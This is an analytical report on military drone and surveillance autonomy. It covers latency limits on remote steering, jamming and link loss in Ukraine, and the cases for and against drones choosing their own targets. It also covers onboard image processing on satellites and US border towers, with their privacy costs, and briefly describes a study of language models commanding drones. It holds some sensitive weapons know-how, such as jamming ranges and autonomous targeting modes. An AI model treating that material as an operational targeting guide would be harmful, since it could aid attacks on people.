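A drone runs several control loops at once, at very different speeds. The autopilot runs the fastest loop, which keeps the aircraft stable by measuring tilt and rotation and adjusting the motors hundreds of times a second. At 400 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 2.5 milliseconds. Visual tracking runs at tens of cycles a second and sets the direction the autopilot flies. Choices about the route, the search area or the target take seconds or longer and determine what the tracker follows. The faster loops keep following the last instruction they received until a new one arrives.

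A remote link has to be fast enough only for the control loops that pass through it. On the Reaper, the US Air Force has automated take-off and landing while keeping people in control of the mission. Traditionally, a crew near the runway flew the take-off and landing by direct radio because the satellite link was too slow, according to Creech Air Force Base's *SLR*, and a distant crew flew the rest of the mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that an onboard autopilot can now take off and land by itself while a crew supervises by satellite.

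Computing alone can make the slowest loop slow. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had large language models, the kind behind chatbots, command drones through functions such as "take off" or "fly to this point". The models ran in data centres or on a laptop on the ground, and an ordinary autopilot flew the drones. The median turn, in which the model reads the latest results and issues its next command, took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds depending on the model, and there was no upper limit on how long a turn could take. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 18 to 93 metres during a median turn.

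The models were also bad at timing. In 110 simulated flights, the researchers asked for a hover of about ten seconds. The hovers lasted between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of the 110 were within two seconds of the request. A language model has no clock, and in this set-up it could let time pass only by calling another function. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that anything with a deadline, such as an emergency stop, should be handled by ordinary code beneath the model. Putting the model on the drone would remove the network delay, but the model would still need time to generate each answer, possibly more on a smaller computer.

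### How much delay can steering tolerate?

Steering by video can fail suddenly as the delay grows. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, simulated a car travelling at 30 km/h, steered by a remote program that kept it in its lane using only camera images. They used a program instead of a human driver so that reactions would not vary between runs. The video normally took about 62 milliseconds to arrive, and at that delay the car completed all 30 runs. With 75 milliseconds added, it completed 93%. With 150 milliseconds added, for a measured delay of about 211, it completed half. In the worst case, with 225 milliseconds added to the video and 100 to the commands, it completed 10%.

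The program corrected errors in delayed images and made no allowance for the delay. It kept turning after the car had returned to the middle of the lane, then had to correct in the other direction, so the car swung from side to side. The car moves only about 1.8 metres in 211 milliseconds, so the distance alone does not explain the failures. A program that predicted the car's movement might have performed better.

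Human pilots tolerated longer delays in a very different task. Thirtyacre had 29 experienced fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with delays of up to 1.25 seconds between moving the controls and seeing the result. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. At 1.25 seconds, their average score for position, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.41 to 0.47 lower than without delay, depending on the type of fight. Their aircraft was better than their opponent's, which helped them keep an advantage despite the delay. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

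These studies don't give a single limit for all vehicles, because a fighter in open sky can stray much farther from its ideal path without crashing than a car in a lane can. The minimum delay over a geostationary link, 0.48 seconds, is longer than the worst total delay in the driving test and almost twice the delay that the pilots handled without a significant loss of performance. A drone that has to hit a moving vehicle through such a link needs onboard tracking. With a good low-orbit or local link, the need for onboard tracking depends more on the video system and the target's movements.

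### When the delay keeps changing

Steering can fail during moments of long delay that the average doesn't show. On the Turkish 5G network that Mehmood and colleagues tested, a command and its acknowledgement took 98 milliseconds on average, but at least 150 in the slowest 5% of measurements and 175 in the slowest 1%. On a private 5G network in Norway, the average was 67.5 milliseconds and the slowest 1% took at least 76. The two trials differed in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the private network alone.

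Much of the variation arises when a connection switches from one mobile mast or satellite to another. A high-flying drone is in view of many masts, so it can switch constantly even when its signal is strong. Chintareddy and colleagues counted 217 switches in an hour, with one about every 8.5 seconds during the high part of the flight. Just over half of the switches shortened the round trip, but the worst added 275 milliseconds, or about eight frames of ordinary video. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports Starlink round trips that were generally below 50 milliseconds but rose to as much as 140 milliseconds about every 13 seconds. It attributes these jumps mainly to switches between satellites or between beams of the same satellite.

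A pilot or a program can correct for a constant delay by aiming ahead by a fixed amount, but that correction is too small when the delay jumps. Engineers can even out the delay by holding back frames that arrive early, but then all the video runs as late as the slow frames. Showing 99% of the video on time over the Turkish network would require a constant delay of about 118 milliseconds, compared with the average of 78. Khalil and Kwon tested only constant delays, so their driving results may be too optimistic for a real mobile network.

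### Which tasks need an onboard computer?

The latency argument is strongest for stabilisation, because a remote computer could not reliably send a correction every few milliseconds. But even a quadcopter that a pilot steers by hand stabilises itself, so the need for onboard stabilisation has no bearing on whether a weapon should recognise or choose targets.

How much onboard processing helps with tracking and the final approach depends on the link and the target. Onboard tracking clearly helps when the target is small or changes direction often, or when the signal passes through a slow satellite link. Remote steering can still work over a fast connection. InternetUA's *Вбивати ворога на відстані* (2026) ("Killing the enemy at a distance") describes a Ukrainian assault regiment's system for flying small drones through Starlink from far behind the front. The regiment reported more than a hundred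 successful combat uses, including attacks and supply deliveries.

Interception leaves less room for delay. Ukraine's Sting interceptor can exceed 340 km/h, or 94 metres a second, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine sets record with 2000 km remote drone control from abroad* (2026). At that speed it covers about 5 metres in 50 milliseconds and 45 metres during a signal's round trip via a geostationary satellite. Yet Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian pilots now down Shaheds thousands of kilometers away* (2026) reports that interceptors controlled from 500 km away brought down two Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. In a test, an operator abroad flew an interceptor about 2,000 km away. Light in an optical fibre covers that distance and back in about 20 milliseconds, so distance alone does not rule out remote interception. Remote interception is easiest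 against a target on a steady course.

Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile air-defence teams from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A half-second link delay would use only a twelfth of those six seconds. The team needs the rest to notice the drone, decide and aim, so the case for automation here rests more on human reaction time than on the link. Onboard steering in the last second would still help an interceptor hit a target that a person had chosen.

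The argument is much weaker for choosing a target on the ground. A useful test is whether the right answer can change while the operator is responding. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of remote help for self-driving cars, lists questions of this kind, such as whether it is safe to merge in front of another car. "Is this the bridge named in the order?" has the same answer ten minutes later, so a half-second delay is no reason to leave that choice to the drone. The same goes for the three armoured vehicles parked behind the trees, since a pilot could mark one on delayed video and let last-mile guidance steer the drone to it.

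The answer to "Is anyone crossing the bridge?" can change within seconds, so a person should answer the question as late as possible, which a working link allows. Even with a two-second delay, the operator sees the bridge almost as it is now. If the drone instead searches an area alone for half an hour, the last human judgement about who might be nearby can be half an hour old.

Better displays can also help people work with delay. Xie and colleagues gave the remote operator a map showing how collision risk would grow with delay, which cut collisions in simulations by a factor of up to nine. Displays help less when one operator supervises too many drones. If twenty drones each request a ten-second check at the same moment, the last one waits more than three minutes, however fast the link is.

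## What happens when the link to the operator is jammed or cut?

When a drone loses its link, it does what its software prescribes. It may return, land, wait, abort the attack, continue to a target that a person has approved, or choose a target itself. Simple drones with no such instruction often crash. Links are lost often enough at the front in Ukraine to make a strong case for onboard navigation and last-mile guidance. The case for onboard target selection also requires that the target be mobile, that nobody can mark it beforehand, and that waiting would do too much harm.

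### How links fail

A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies that the drone's radio uses. Commands get through only while the pilot's signal is strong enough compared with the noise. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so for similar antennas:

signal ÷ noise = (pilot's power ÷ jammer's power) × (distance to jammer ÷ distance to pilot)²

Suppose a pilot is flying a drone toward a tank 10 km away, and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter stands next to the tank. When the drone is halfway there, it receives the pilot's signal and the jammer's noise at equal strength. At 250 metres from the tank, the noise is about 1,500 times stronger. A real jammer has to spread its power over all the frequencies the drone might be using, so the area it protects is smaller than this example suggests.

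CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, gives a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres for the portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment. A drone travelling at 30 metres a second would have to fly without its operator link for ten seconds to cover 300 metres. Other Russian jammers powered by large generators cover much wider areas.

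The video travels from the drone to the pilot, who is much farther from the jammer, so the pilot may still see the tank on the screen after the drone has stopped responding to commands.

Links also fail without jamming. The radio waves that drones use travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. On flat ground the limit in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the pilot's antenna is 2 metres up, the link reaches about 47 km to a drone at 100 metres, but only about 10 km to a drone at 1 metre. Hills, trees and buildings shorten these distances. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes the author's six months as a volunteer with a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) attack drones. The drones often lost contact near the ground, just before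 impact, and could not reach some targets because a hill or tall building stood in the way.

Satellite navigation can fail separately from the pilot's link. Its signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive very weak, so a jammer can easily overpower them. A spoofer transmits false signals that give the drone a wrong position. The Ukrainian defence ministry treats this as a threat to drones more than 50 km behind the front, according to Konyk (2026), in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*. The cheap drones that Jajcay's team flew had no satellite receiver, so a navigator who knew the terrain gave the pilot directions.

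A crew may also switch off the link. An enemy with direction-finding equipment can locate a transmitter, and often the people next to it, so a drone that needs no commands for most of its flight makes its crew harder to find.

### How much does onboard guidance help?

By Jajcay's count, the team's drones hit the intended target in 43% of sorties, and enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31%. Unannounced jamming by their own side caused about another 3% to fail, and interference from other drones caused at least 3% to fail. The hit rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference.

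Of every 100 sorties, 37 were lost to jamming and interference, and 43 of the other 63 hit their target. If a perfect link had let the lost sorties go as well as the rest, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to roughly 68%, or 1.6 times as high. Last-mile guidance alone would raise it less, because it cannot help a drone that loses contact before the pilot has marked a target.

CSIS reports a much larger gain. In its study, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, which it describes as making success three to four times more likely. That description fits only a starting rate near 20%, since going from 10% to 70% is a sevenfold increase. The starting rate also depends on the pilots. Elsewhere the study gives 10–15% for most missions with cheap FPV drones and 30–50% for highly skilled operators. If skilled crews received the new equipment first,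 some of the improvement would be due to their skill.

The 70–80% figure comes from interviews in which people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that it was correct. CSIS does not base it on a published count of sorties, and companies that sell guidance systems benefit from a high number. The definition of a hit is also fairly loose, since operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable impact radius", which will usually include the tank but not necessarily its weak spot. Jajcay's estimate of 68% with a perfect link makes 70% believable under good conditions, but the claimed three- to fourfold improvement is much less certain.

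CSIS reports that onboard models now recognise targets from an average of 1 km away in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres previously. A portable jammer reaches about 300 metres, so a drone that has to come that close may lose its link before the pilot can mark a target. At 1 km, the pilot can mark it while the link still works.

But a range does not measure how often the model is right at that distance. The tank in the earlier example, eight pixels long at 500 metres, would be four pixels long at 1 km and two at 2 km, so recognition at those distances needs a zoom lens or a much sharper image. The 1 km figure matches what ZIR, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told CSIS about its own product.

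Early machine-learning drones had trouble staying locked on to a target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then veered away at the last minute. It found that Russia and Ukraine both had difficulty with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic control instead.

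Onboard guidance has since spread widely. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) says it has "largely solved" the jamming problem that Jajcay described. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source who says most strikes with the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition, now use AI guidance. Ukraine used those 10,000 Hornets in just three months. RSIS (2026) cites analysts' assessment that medium-range drones carried out 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026.

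Onboard guidance probably helps a great deal against jamming, but the public evidence does not show how much. None of these figures is a hit rate, and one cannot be calculated from the Hornet total and the strike count because they cover different months and different sets of targets. A Ukrainian operator with the call sign Chicago, interviewed by NV (2026), also warned against crediting the recent improvement to one drone, because crews had gained experience and were working more closely with intelligence units.

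### Alternatives to onboard autonomy

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it. Commands and video travel through the cable, so a radio jammer has nothing to disrupt, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. The drone can fly behind hills and inside buildings. Jajcay notes that it can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle, because it doesn't have to power a radio transmitter. The Atlantic Council credits Russian fibre-optic drones with helping to make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025.

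The cable limits where the drone can go. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives a typical range of 15 to 25 km and says the spool weighs more than a kilogram. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports of 50 and even 65 km. The extra weight makes the drone slower and harder to control. The cable can tangle or snag if the drone circles or turns back, so some pilots Jajcay knew refused to use fibre. In January 2026, a Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones made up at most 15% of all drones along the front.

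The price of fibre has also risen, from about $4–5 per kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30 in early 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. Twenty kilometres of cable at those prices costs $400 to $600, while Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) puts a complete radio-controlled FPV drone at as little as $350. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that its last-mile guidance module cost around $50 to $100. Price alone may therefore push armies towards onboard guidance even where a cable would work. But Ukraine has kept buying fibre. By April 2026 it had received fibre-optic drones equal to more than 92% of the previous year's total of 374,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

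Some radios resist jamming, for example by switching frequencies rapidly. This can work well on larger aircraft. CSIS describes a test in Ukraine in which the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone, kept flying despite seven powerful jammers. Such radios were still rare on FPV drones when Jajcay served, because makers used analogue ones to keep costs down. Even a good radio is at a disadvantage close to the target, where the drone is much nearer to the jammer than to the pilot.

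A satellite link avoids much of this problem because its antenna points at the sky, away from jammers on the ground. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov Corps says the unit's medium-range drones use Starlink and other, secret links at distances of up to 250 km. Rob Lee, a military analyst quoted by Kyiv Independent, calls Starlink almost impossible to jam. But its users depend on a private company, and Russian forces have lost nearly all access to it. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* reported in October 2026 that disruptions to the service threatened Ukraine's progress in shooting down jet-powered drones. Ground robots have also lost the signal under trees.

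When hills or the radio horizon would block the link, a second drone can hover high up between the pilot and the attack drone and relay the signals. This requires another aircraft and people to operate it, and Kostiuk and colleagues note that the enemy can easily detect relays. A relay also helps against jamming because it is closer to the attack drone than the pilot is, but a jammer beside the target is usually closer still.

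A weapon needs no link to its operator if the crew programs the coordinates of its target, such as a bridge or depot, before launch. But the weapon still has to determine its own position. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Better receivers can reverse such losses. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, which researchers attribute to modernised satellite navigation.

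Drones can also navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Some Ukrainian long-range drones do this along routes of more than 1,000 points, according to CSIS. This reduces the need for communications but takes considerable preparation: one operator received a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission. Stored coordinates are also useless for hitting a vehicle that has since moved.

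### What a drone can do after losing its link

The crew or manufacturer has to decide before the flight what the drone should do if the link drops. The main options differ in the equipment they need and in who chooses the target.

| Instruction | What it needs | Main drawback | Who chooses the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Onboard navigation | Can lead the enemy to the crew | No attack |
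| Land | Somewhere to land | Leaves an armed drone on the ground | No attack |
| Wait for the link | Battery power and a way to hold position | The target may leave, or the enemy may shoot the drone down | Nobody yet |
| Abort | A safe place to crash or a way to disarm | Loses the drone | No attack |
| Continue to an approved target | Coordinates or last-mile guidance | Nobody can call off the attack | A person |
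| Choose a new target | Recognition model, target profile and selection rule | Nobody can correct a recognition error | The drone |

A drone can combine several of these, for example by waiting two minutes and then returning. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) describes landing and returning as the usual programmed responses to jamming. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, the drone can instead hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, where the pilot can take over again. CSIS calls this cruise control. None of these responses requires the drone to recognise anything.

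ZIR's software goes further. CSIS reports that crews can load a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. The Ukrainian defence ministry describes a similar transfer of control on its medium-range drones. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports that an operator flies the drone to an assigned map square, where onboard software takes over navigation, recognises military equipment and marks it as a target.

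The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* states that a human operator still makes the final choice of target and gives the order to attack. The Azov officer described the unit's policy the same way, but added that the whole process could also run without human involvement. Whether the policy holds in practice depends on what the drone is instructed to do when the link is lost. A drone that aborts when it cannot get an answer leaves the decision with the operator. One that attacks the best match instead follows the same procedure while the link works, but the operator no longer makes the decision once the link is lost.

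### Does a lost link justify letting the drone choose?

The communications-denied argument for autonomy is that the enemy will cut the link and the attack must still go ahead, so the drone has to do whatever the operator would have done. How much autonomy this justifies depends on what the operator had left to do when the link was cut.

A drone that loses its link needs only onboard navigation to reach a bridge with known coordinates. If a pilot has already marked a tank from a kilometre away, the drone only has to steer towards it, and a portable jammer beside the tank would cut the link too late to prevent the attack. In these cases, the risk of jamming justifies onboard navigation and last-mile guidance, but not onboard target selection.

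A drone has to choose its own target only if nobody could do so earlier. The best military case for letting it choose comes from attacks on moving targets far behind the front. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes an hour and a half to reach a road 150 km away. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h covers 90 km in that time, so a crew cannot usefully mark it at launch. The Azov officer described assigning sections of road to different units and sending drones there in "hunting mode", with intelligence officers specifying which kinds of vehicle and cargo to look for. Those instructions describe only a class of targets, so either an operator or the drone must still choose the individual lorry.

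Waiting can be risky too. The Azov officer estimated that a car taking fuel to the front carries about 40 litres, while a tanker farther back carries several tonnes. If the drone lets the tanker pass, Russian units get the fuel, and the drone may run out of battery or be shot down with a shotgun. An air-defence launcher is a more urgent target because it can shoot down the aircraft that follow. A commander who expects to lose contact with a drone near such targets has a serious reason to want a weapon that can choose its own targets.

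But jamming has not been worst where crews most need a drone to choose its own target. Jajcay's team lost nearly a third of its sorties to jamming near the front, where a pilot can often mark the target before the drone enters the jammed area. The drones that hunt along roads have to hit moving targets, but their satellite links let crews approve an attack on a lorry seconds after first seeing it. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare made up only about 10% of Russia's efforts against drones. Nets, guns and interceptors made up much of the rest, and a drone that picks its own target is just as vulnerable to those.

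Starlink's disruptions show that Ukraine cannot count on the link, and an enemy able to block satellite communications over a large area would make it much harder to keep a person involved. Russia already has a stronger reason than Ukraine to want drones that can choose their own targets, because it has lost access to Starlink and has no comparable service. Armies also buy weapons for future wars, in which jamming may be worse.

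When the link is jammed, a commander can sometimes wait. Jajcay found that when Russian units switched on their jammers, their own drones could not fly either, which gives them a reason to switch the jammers off. If the target is a parked tank within 20 km, the crew can try again later or send a fibre-optic drone. A launcher 100 km behind the front is out of reach of any cable in use and may drive off within minutes of firing. If the satellite link fails there too, before anyone has marked the launcher, the commander must either let the drone select the target or let the launcher escape.

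## Why do surveillance platforms process images on board?

Surveillance platforms process images on board mainly because their cameras collect more than a radio link can carry or a person can watch. Jamming and half-second delays matter less for a satellite or border tower than for an attack drone. The link from a satellite or tower usually works, but sending every image would exceed its capacity or cost too much. Sending only a list of detected objects solves that problem, but nobody can later check an image that the platform deleted.

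### How much data a list of detections saves

Bandwidth alone is a weak reason to put a recognition model on a drone with one ordinary camera, because many drone radios can carry the compressed video. Uncompressed 1080p colour video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits a second, but compression can cut that to around 5 megabits. A list of 100 detected objects at 100 bytes each, sent once a second, takes 80 kilobits a second. That is almost 19,000 times less than the uncompressed video, but only about 60 times less than the compressed video.

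Limited bandwidth is an especially strong reason to process images on board when the platform carries a wide-area camera, which films a whole town at once. *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas* describes ARGUS-IS, a camera that the US military was developing around 2008 for an uncrewed helicopter. The camera combined 368 sensors of five megapixels each, enough to cover about 41 square kilometres at 15 centimetres per pixel. In 24-bit colour at 12 frames a second, it would produce about 530 gigabits a second before compression, while the aircraft's link carried 0.274 gigabits a second.

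A defence official told AFCEA, a military electronics association, that no existing data link could carry the full imagery from ARGUS-IS. The aircraft therefore sent down only parts of the picture. Operators on the ground could place at least 65 small video windows anywhere in the scene and have a window follow a chosen target. At full resolution, 65 windows contain about 1% of the camera's pixels. For the rest of the area, the aircraft sent small images of vehicle-sized moving objects. Camera resolution has since increased. *Gorgon Stare Benefits & Features*, from the manufacturer SNC, lists 8.1 gigapixels for Gorgon Stare, more than four times as many as ARGUS-IS, and over 100,000 combat flight hours.

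An imaging satellite can usually send large files only while it passes over a ground station. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a ship detector could reduce the data a satellite sends. They tested it on 68 satellite scenes of harbours, busy coasts and canals, using a type of processor board that engineers are considering for satellites. Processing took an average of 5.6 seconds per scene. The researchers then used the detector's measured errors to estimate how much data each way of sending the results would require.

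| What the satellite sends | Data for an average scene | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 1,304 MB | None |
| Every square tile with a detection in it | 374 MB | 2% |
| Full scene, with everything but the detected ships compressed 20 to 1 | 100 MB | None, but 17% appear only in the compressed part |
| A small picture of each detection | 37 MB | 17% |
| A list of detections | 0.004 MB | 17%, and no picture of the others |

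Over a slow link of 10 kilobits a second, the list would take about three seconds to send and the full scene twelve days. Lossless compression would shrink the full scene by a factor of two or three, which hardly changes the comparison. The 2% figure for tiles depends on crowded water, where a ship the detector misses often shares a tile with one it finds. Goudemant and colleagues expect that on the open sea, where a tile usually holds a single ship, tiles would lose about as many ships as small pictures do.

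### Skipping clouds, cueing sensors and following ships

The simplest use of onboard recognition is to avoid taking useless pictures. Clouds block a satellite's view of the ground up to two-thirds of the time, according to *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), from JPL, a NASA research centre. In July 2025 JPL tested a way to avoid them on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite. The satellite tilts forward, photographs the area about 500 km ahead, finds the clouds, then tilts back and photographs only clear ground, all in 60 to 90 seconds. It covers 500 km in about 67 seconds, so it would rarely have time to send the first picture down and wait for instructions.

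Satellites have also begun to detect objects of military interest. The American satellite company Planet announced that its Pelican-4 satellite photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, on 25 March 2026 and used its onboard computer to detect the aircraft there. Planet wants to cut the time between taking an image and delivering results from hours to minutes, but it published no measured delivery time or accuracy figure. Thind, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* that Italy's IRIDE programme aims to provide first information on burnt land in minutes to hours, compared with days for the European forest-fire service. They were still integrating the onboard model, and they describe most AI in orbit as demonstrations.

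Delays of minutes matter most when one sensor has to direct another to something it has detected, which operators call tipping and cueing. A ship sailing at 20 knots could be anywhere within about 30 square kilometres after five minutes. After an hour, the area is about 4,300 square kilometres, and a high-resolution camera might have to take many pictures to find the ship again. JPL proposes that a leading satellite analyse its own images and send a trailing one the locations to observe. It planned a one-year demonstration for 2026–27 of satellites assigning tasks to one another. False detections do more harm in such a system because each one can waste a second satellite's observing time.

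Onboard software can also track objects between passes without storing the images. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes using the CogniSAT-6 satellite to compare ships on two passes, usually two or three days apart. On the first pass, the satellite stored each ship's position, length and width. On the second, the software matched each new detection with a stored ship of similar size in nearly the same place. It then reported only the unmatched ships, since the others had apparently not moved. The researchers say this cuts the data from gigabytes to bytes and the response time from hours to minutes.

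In all but one of the tests, more than 80% of the pairings were plausible in size and position. But when the researchers checked the pairings against identity signals from the ships' radio transponders, in some tests they could confirm that only a third were the same ship. Some of the other pairings may also have been right, because not every ship was transmitting. However, similar ships often anchor in the same places. If one tanker leaves and another of the same size takes its place, the software records them as a single ship that stayed put and misses the departure and arrival it is meant to detect.

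### What still needs a central computer

The researchers did the transponder check on the ground, where they could combine two sources. The satellite had only sizes and positions. Castro Traba and colleagues suggest adding a transponder receiver to future satellites, which would bring that comparison on board, but a platform can't carry a receiver for every source an analyst might want to consult.

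Border towers have the same limitation. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has bought hundreds of towers but has not finished the Common Operating Picture, the software that was supposed to bring them and other sensors together on one screen. The software received no funding in 2024 or 2025 and was effectively on pause, according to the *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. CBP has since made it a project within the tower program. GAO reports that some towers meanwhile share data through Lattice, a commercial software program.

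Comparisons over a long period need an archive. To detect earthquake damage to a building, a model needs a picture from before the earthquake, and a small satellite does not carry pictures of every city. *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites (2026)* proposes sending up a compressed version of the old image when the satellite needs it, which takes less than 10 megabytes for an area the size of Paris. The satellite can then do the comparison itself, but it still depends on a computer on the ground to store the archive and select the right image.

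Developers also need images on the ground to retrain their models. The European Space Agency designed its Φsat-2 satellite to analyse images on board and send down the results. According to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025), the team decided during nine months of checks after launch to release much fuller image data as well, because developers needed it to build and train their software. If a platform sends only its detections, developers don't get the examples they need most, which are the objects it missed. Large models that can answer open-ended questions about an archive also remain on the ground.

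### What disappears with the images

An analyst who receives only a list of detections, without the full scene, cannot search for ships that the model missed or correct the type it gave to the ships it found. Goudemant and colleagues' detector gave the wrong type to about one in seven of the ships it found, and an analyst with a picture could correct many of those labels.

Each entry in their list takes up nine bytes, which hold the corners of a box, a type, a score and the tile number. If targeting software at a headquarters receives the entry "warship, 0.8", nothing in the entry shows that the ship is picking up survivors or that fishing boats surround it. The officer who sees the entry on a map may not know that no person has looked at the picture. After an attack, investigators would have only the same nine bytes, so they could establish what the model calculated but not whether it was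 right.

A platform can store the imagery it doesn't transmit. Logos Technologies says its BlackKite-I, a 13 kg infrared camera for watching a city-sized area, tracks moving objects on board and can store eight hours of imagery for operators to consult during the flight. Storage preserves the evidence only if the aircraft returns and someone retrieves the files before new ones overwrite them. It therefore works well on a border tower but poorly on a drone that the enemy may shoot down.

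Operators could also audit the deletions by sending down a random sample of tiles in which the model found nothing. If 1% of those tiles actually contain a ship, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. With Goudemant and colleagues' tile size, the sample would take up about 1.4 gigabytes, slightly more than one full scene. That is little extra data for a satellite that photographs many scenes a day, and it would let operators estimate how much the model misses.

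### Watching borders and homes

Border agencies' main difficulty is a shortage of people to watch the screens. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found that the number of people the agency caught near the Canadian border more than tripled from 2019 to 2024. The agency installed more cameras and sensors over the same period, but had too few specialists to monitor them. Onboard recognition lets a tower alert an agent only when it detects something. Processing images on board also makes remote sites cheaper to connect. Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports that a new tower from the contractor GDIT can use a satellite link because it doesn't have to transmit full-quality video.

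US law now requires this kind of automation. The 2025 budget act, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), provides about $6.2 billion for border technology and bars CBP from spending it on towers that lack tested "autonomous" capabilities. The towers must detect, identify, classify and track "items of interest" without continuous human control. The act doesn't specify where the model must run, so a tower that streamed its video to a server could also qualify. According to GAO, CBP has about 800 towers and plans to have 2,300, all autonomous, by March 2034. This expansion would hardly be practical without automation. Even if one person could watch ten towers, watching 2,300 around the clock would take nearly 1,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

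It is less clear whether the towers help agents catch people. A 2020 study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Defense One, found that towers in some places made catching people harder because they took detours to avoid the towers. Those detours can be dangerous. A 2025 study in the journal *Political Geography* found that people who avoided the watched areas lost twice as much water on the way. Neither study covered towers with AI. A continuous line of AI towers might leave no unwatched route, or it might push people onto even harsher ground, as experts warned The Markup (2024).

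The towers also watch people who live near the border. *Trump’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) gives some fixed towers a range of about 13 km. On flat ground, that range covers about 530 square kilometres. Nayda Alvarez, whose family owns land on the Rio Grande, told Santana about finding cameras on the property and a tower a quarter of a mile from the house. The digital-rights group EFF objects that the network films towns, school playgrounds and backyards indiscriminately. CBP is also interested in surveillance beyond the border zone. In a presentation obtained by The Intercept (2025), the agency told companies it wanted advanced AI to monitor urban residential areas.

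Onboard processing could protect privacy if towers deleted every picture without a relevant detection, because fewer officials would see people in their gardens. But a list of detections can still record people's movements. At 100 objects a second, the list described at the start of this section adds up to about 315 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so an agency could keep it indefinitely. Most entries would be labelled only "person" or "vehicle", but they become a record of somebody's life when central software joins them across towers or links them to number plates. The unfinished Common Operating Picture is therefore as important for privacy as the towers.

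The labels can also include suspicions that a camera can't confirm. A GDIT vice-president told Defense One that the company's supplier had trained its models to recognise, among other things, "a person with a backpack that's full of potential contraband". A camera can't see inside a closed backpack, and a hiker's looks much like a smuggler's. GDIT also advertises that it can update the towers' software remotely, so the categories they detect could change without any visible change to them. Section 90004 sets no limits on those categories or on how long CBP may keep the detections, although other laws may.

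## Which weapons have chosen their own targets in combat?

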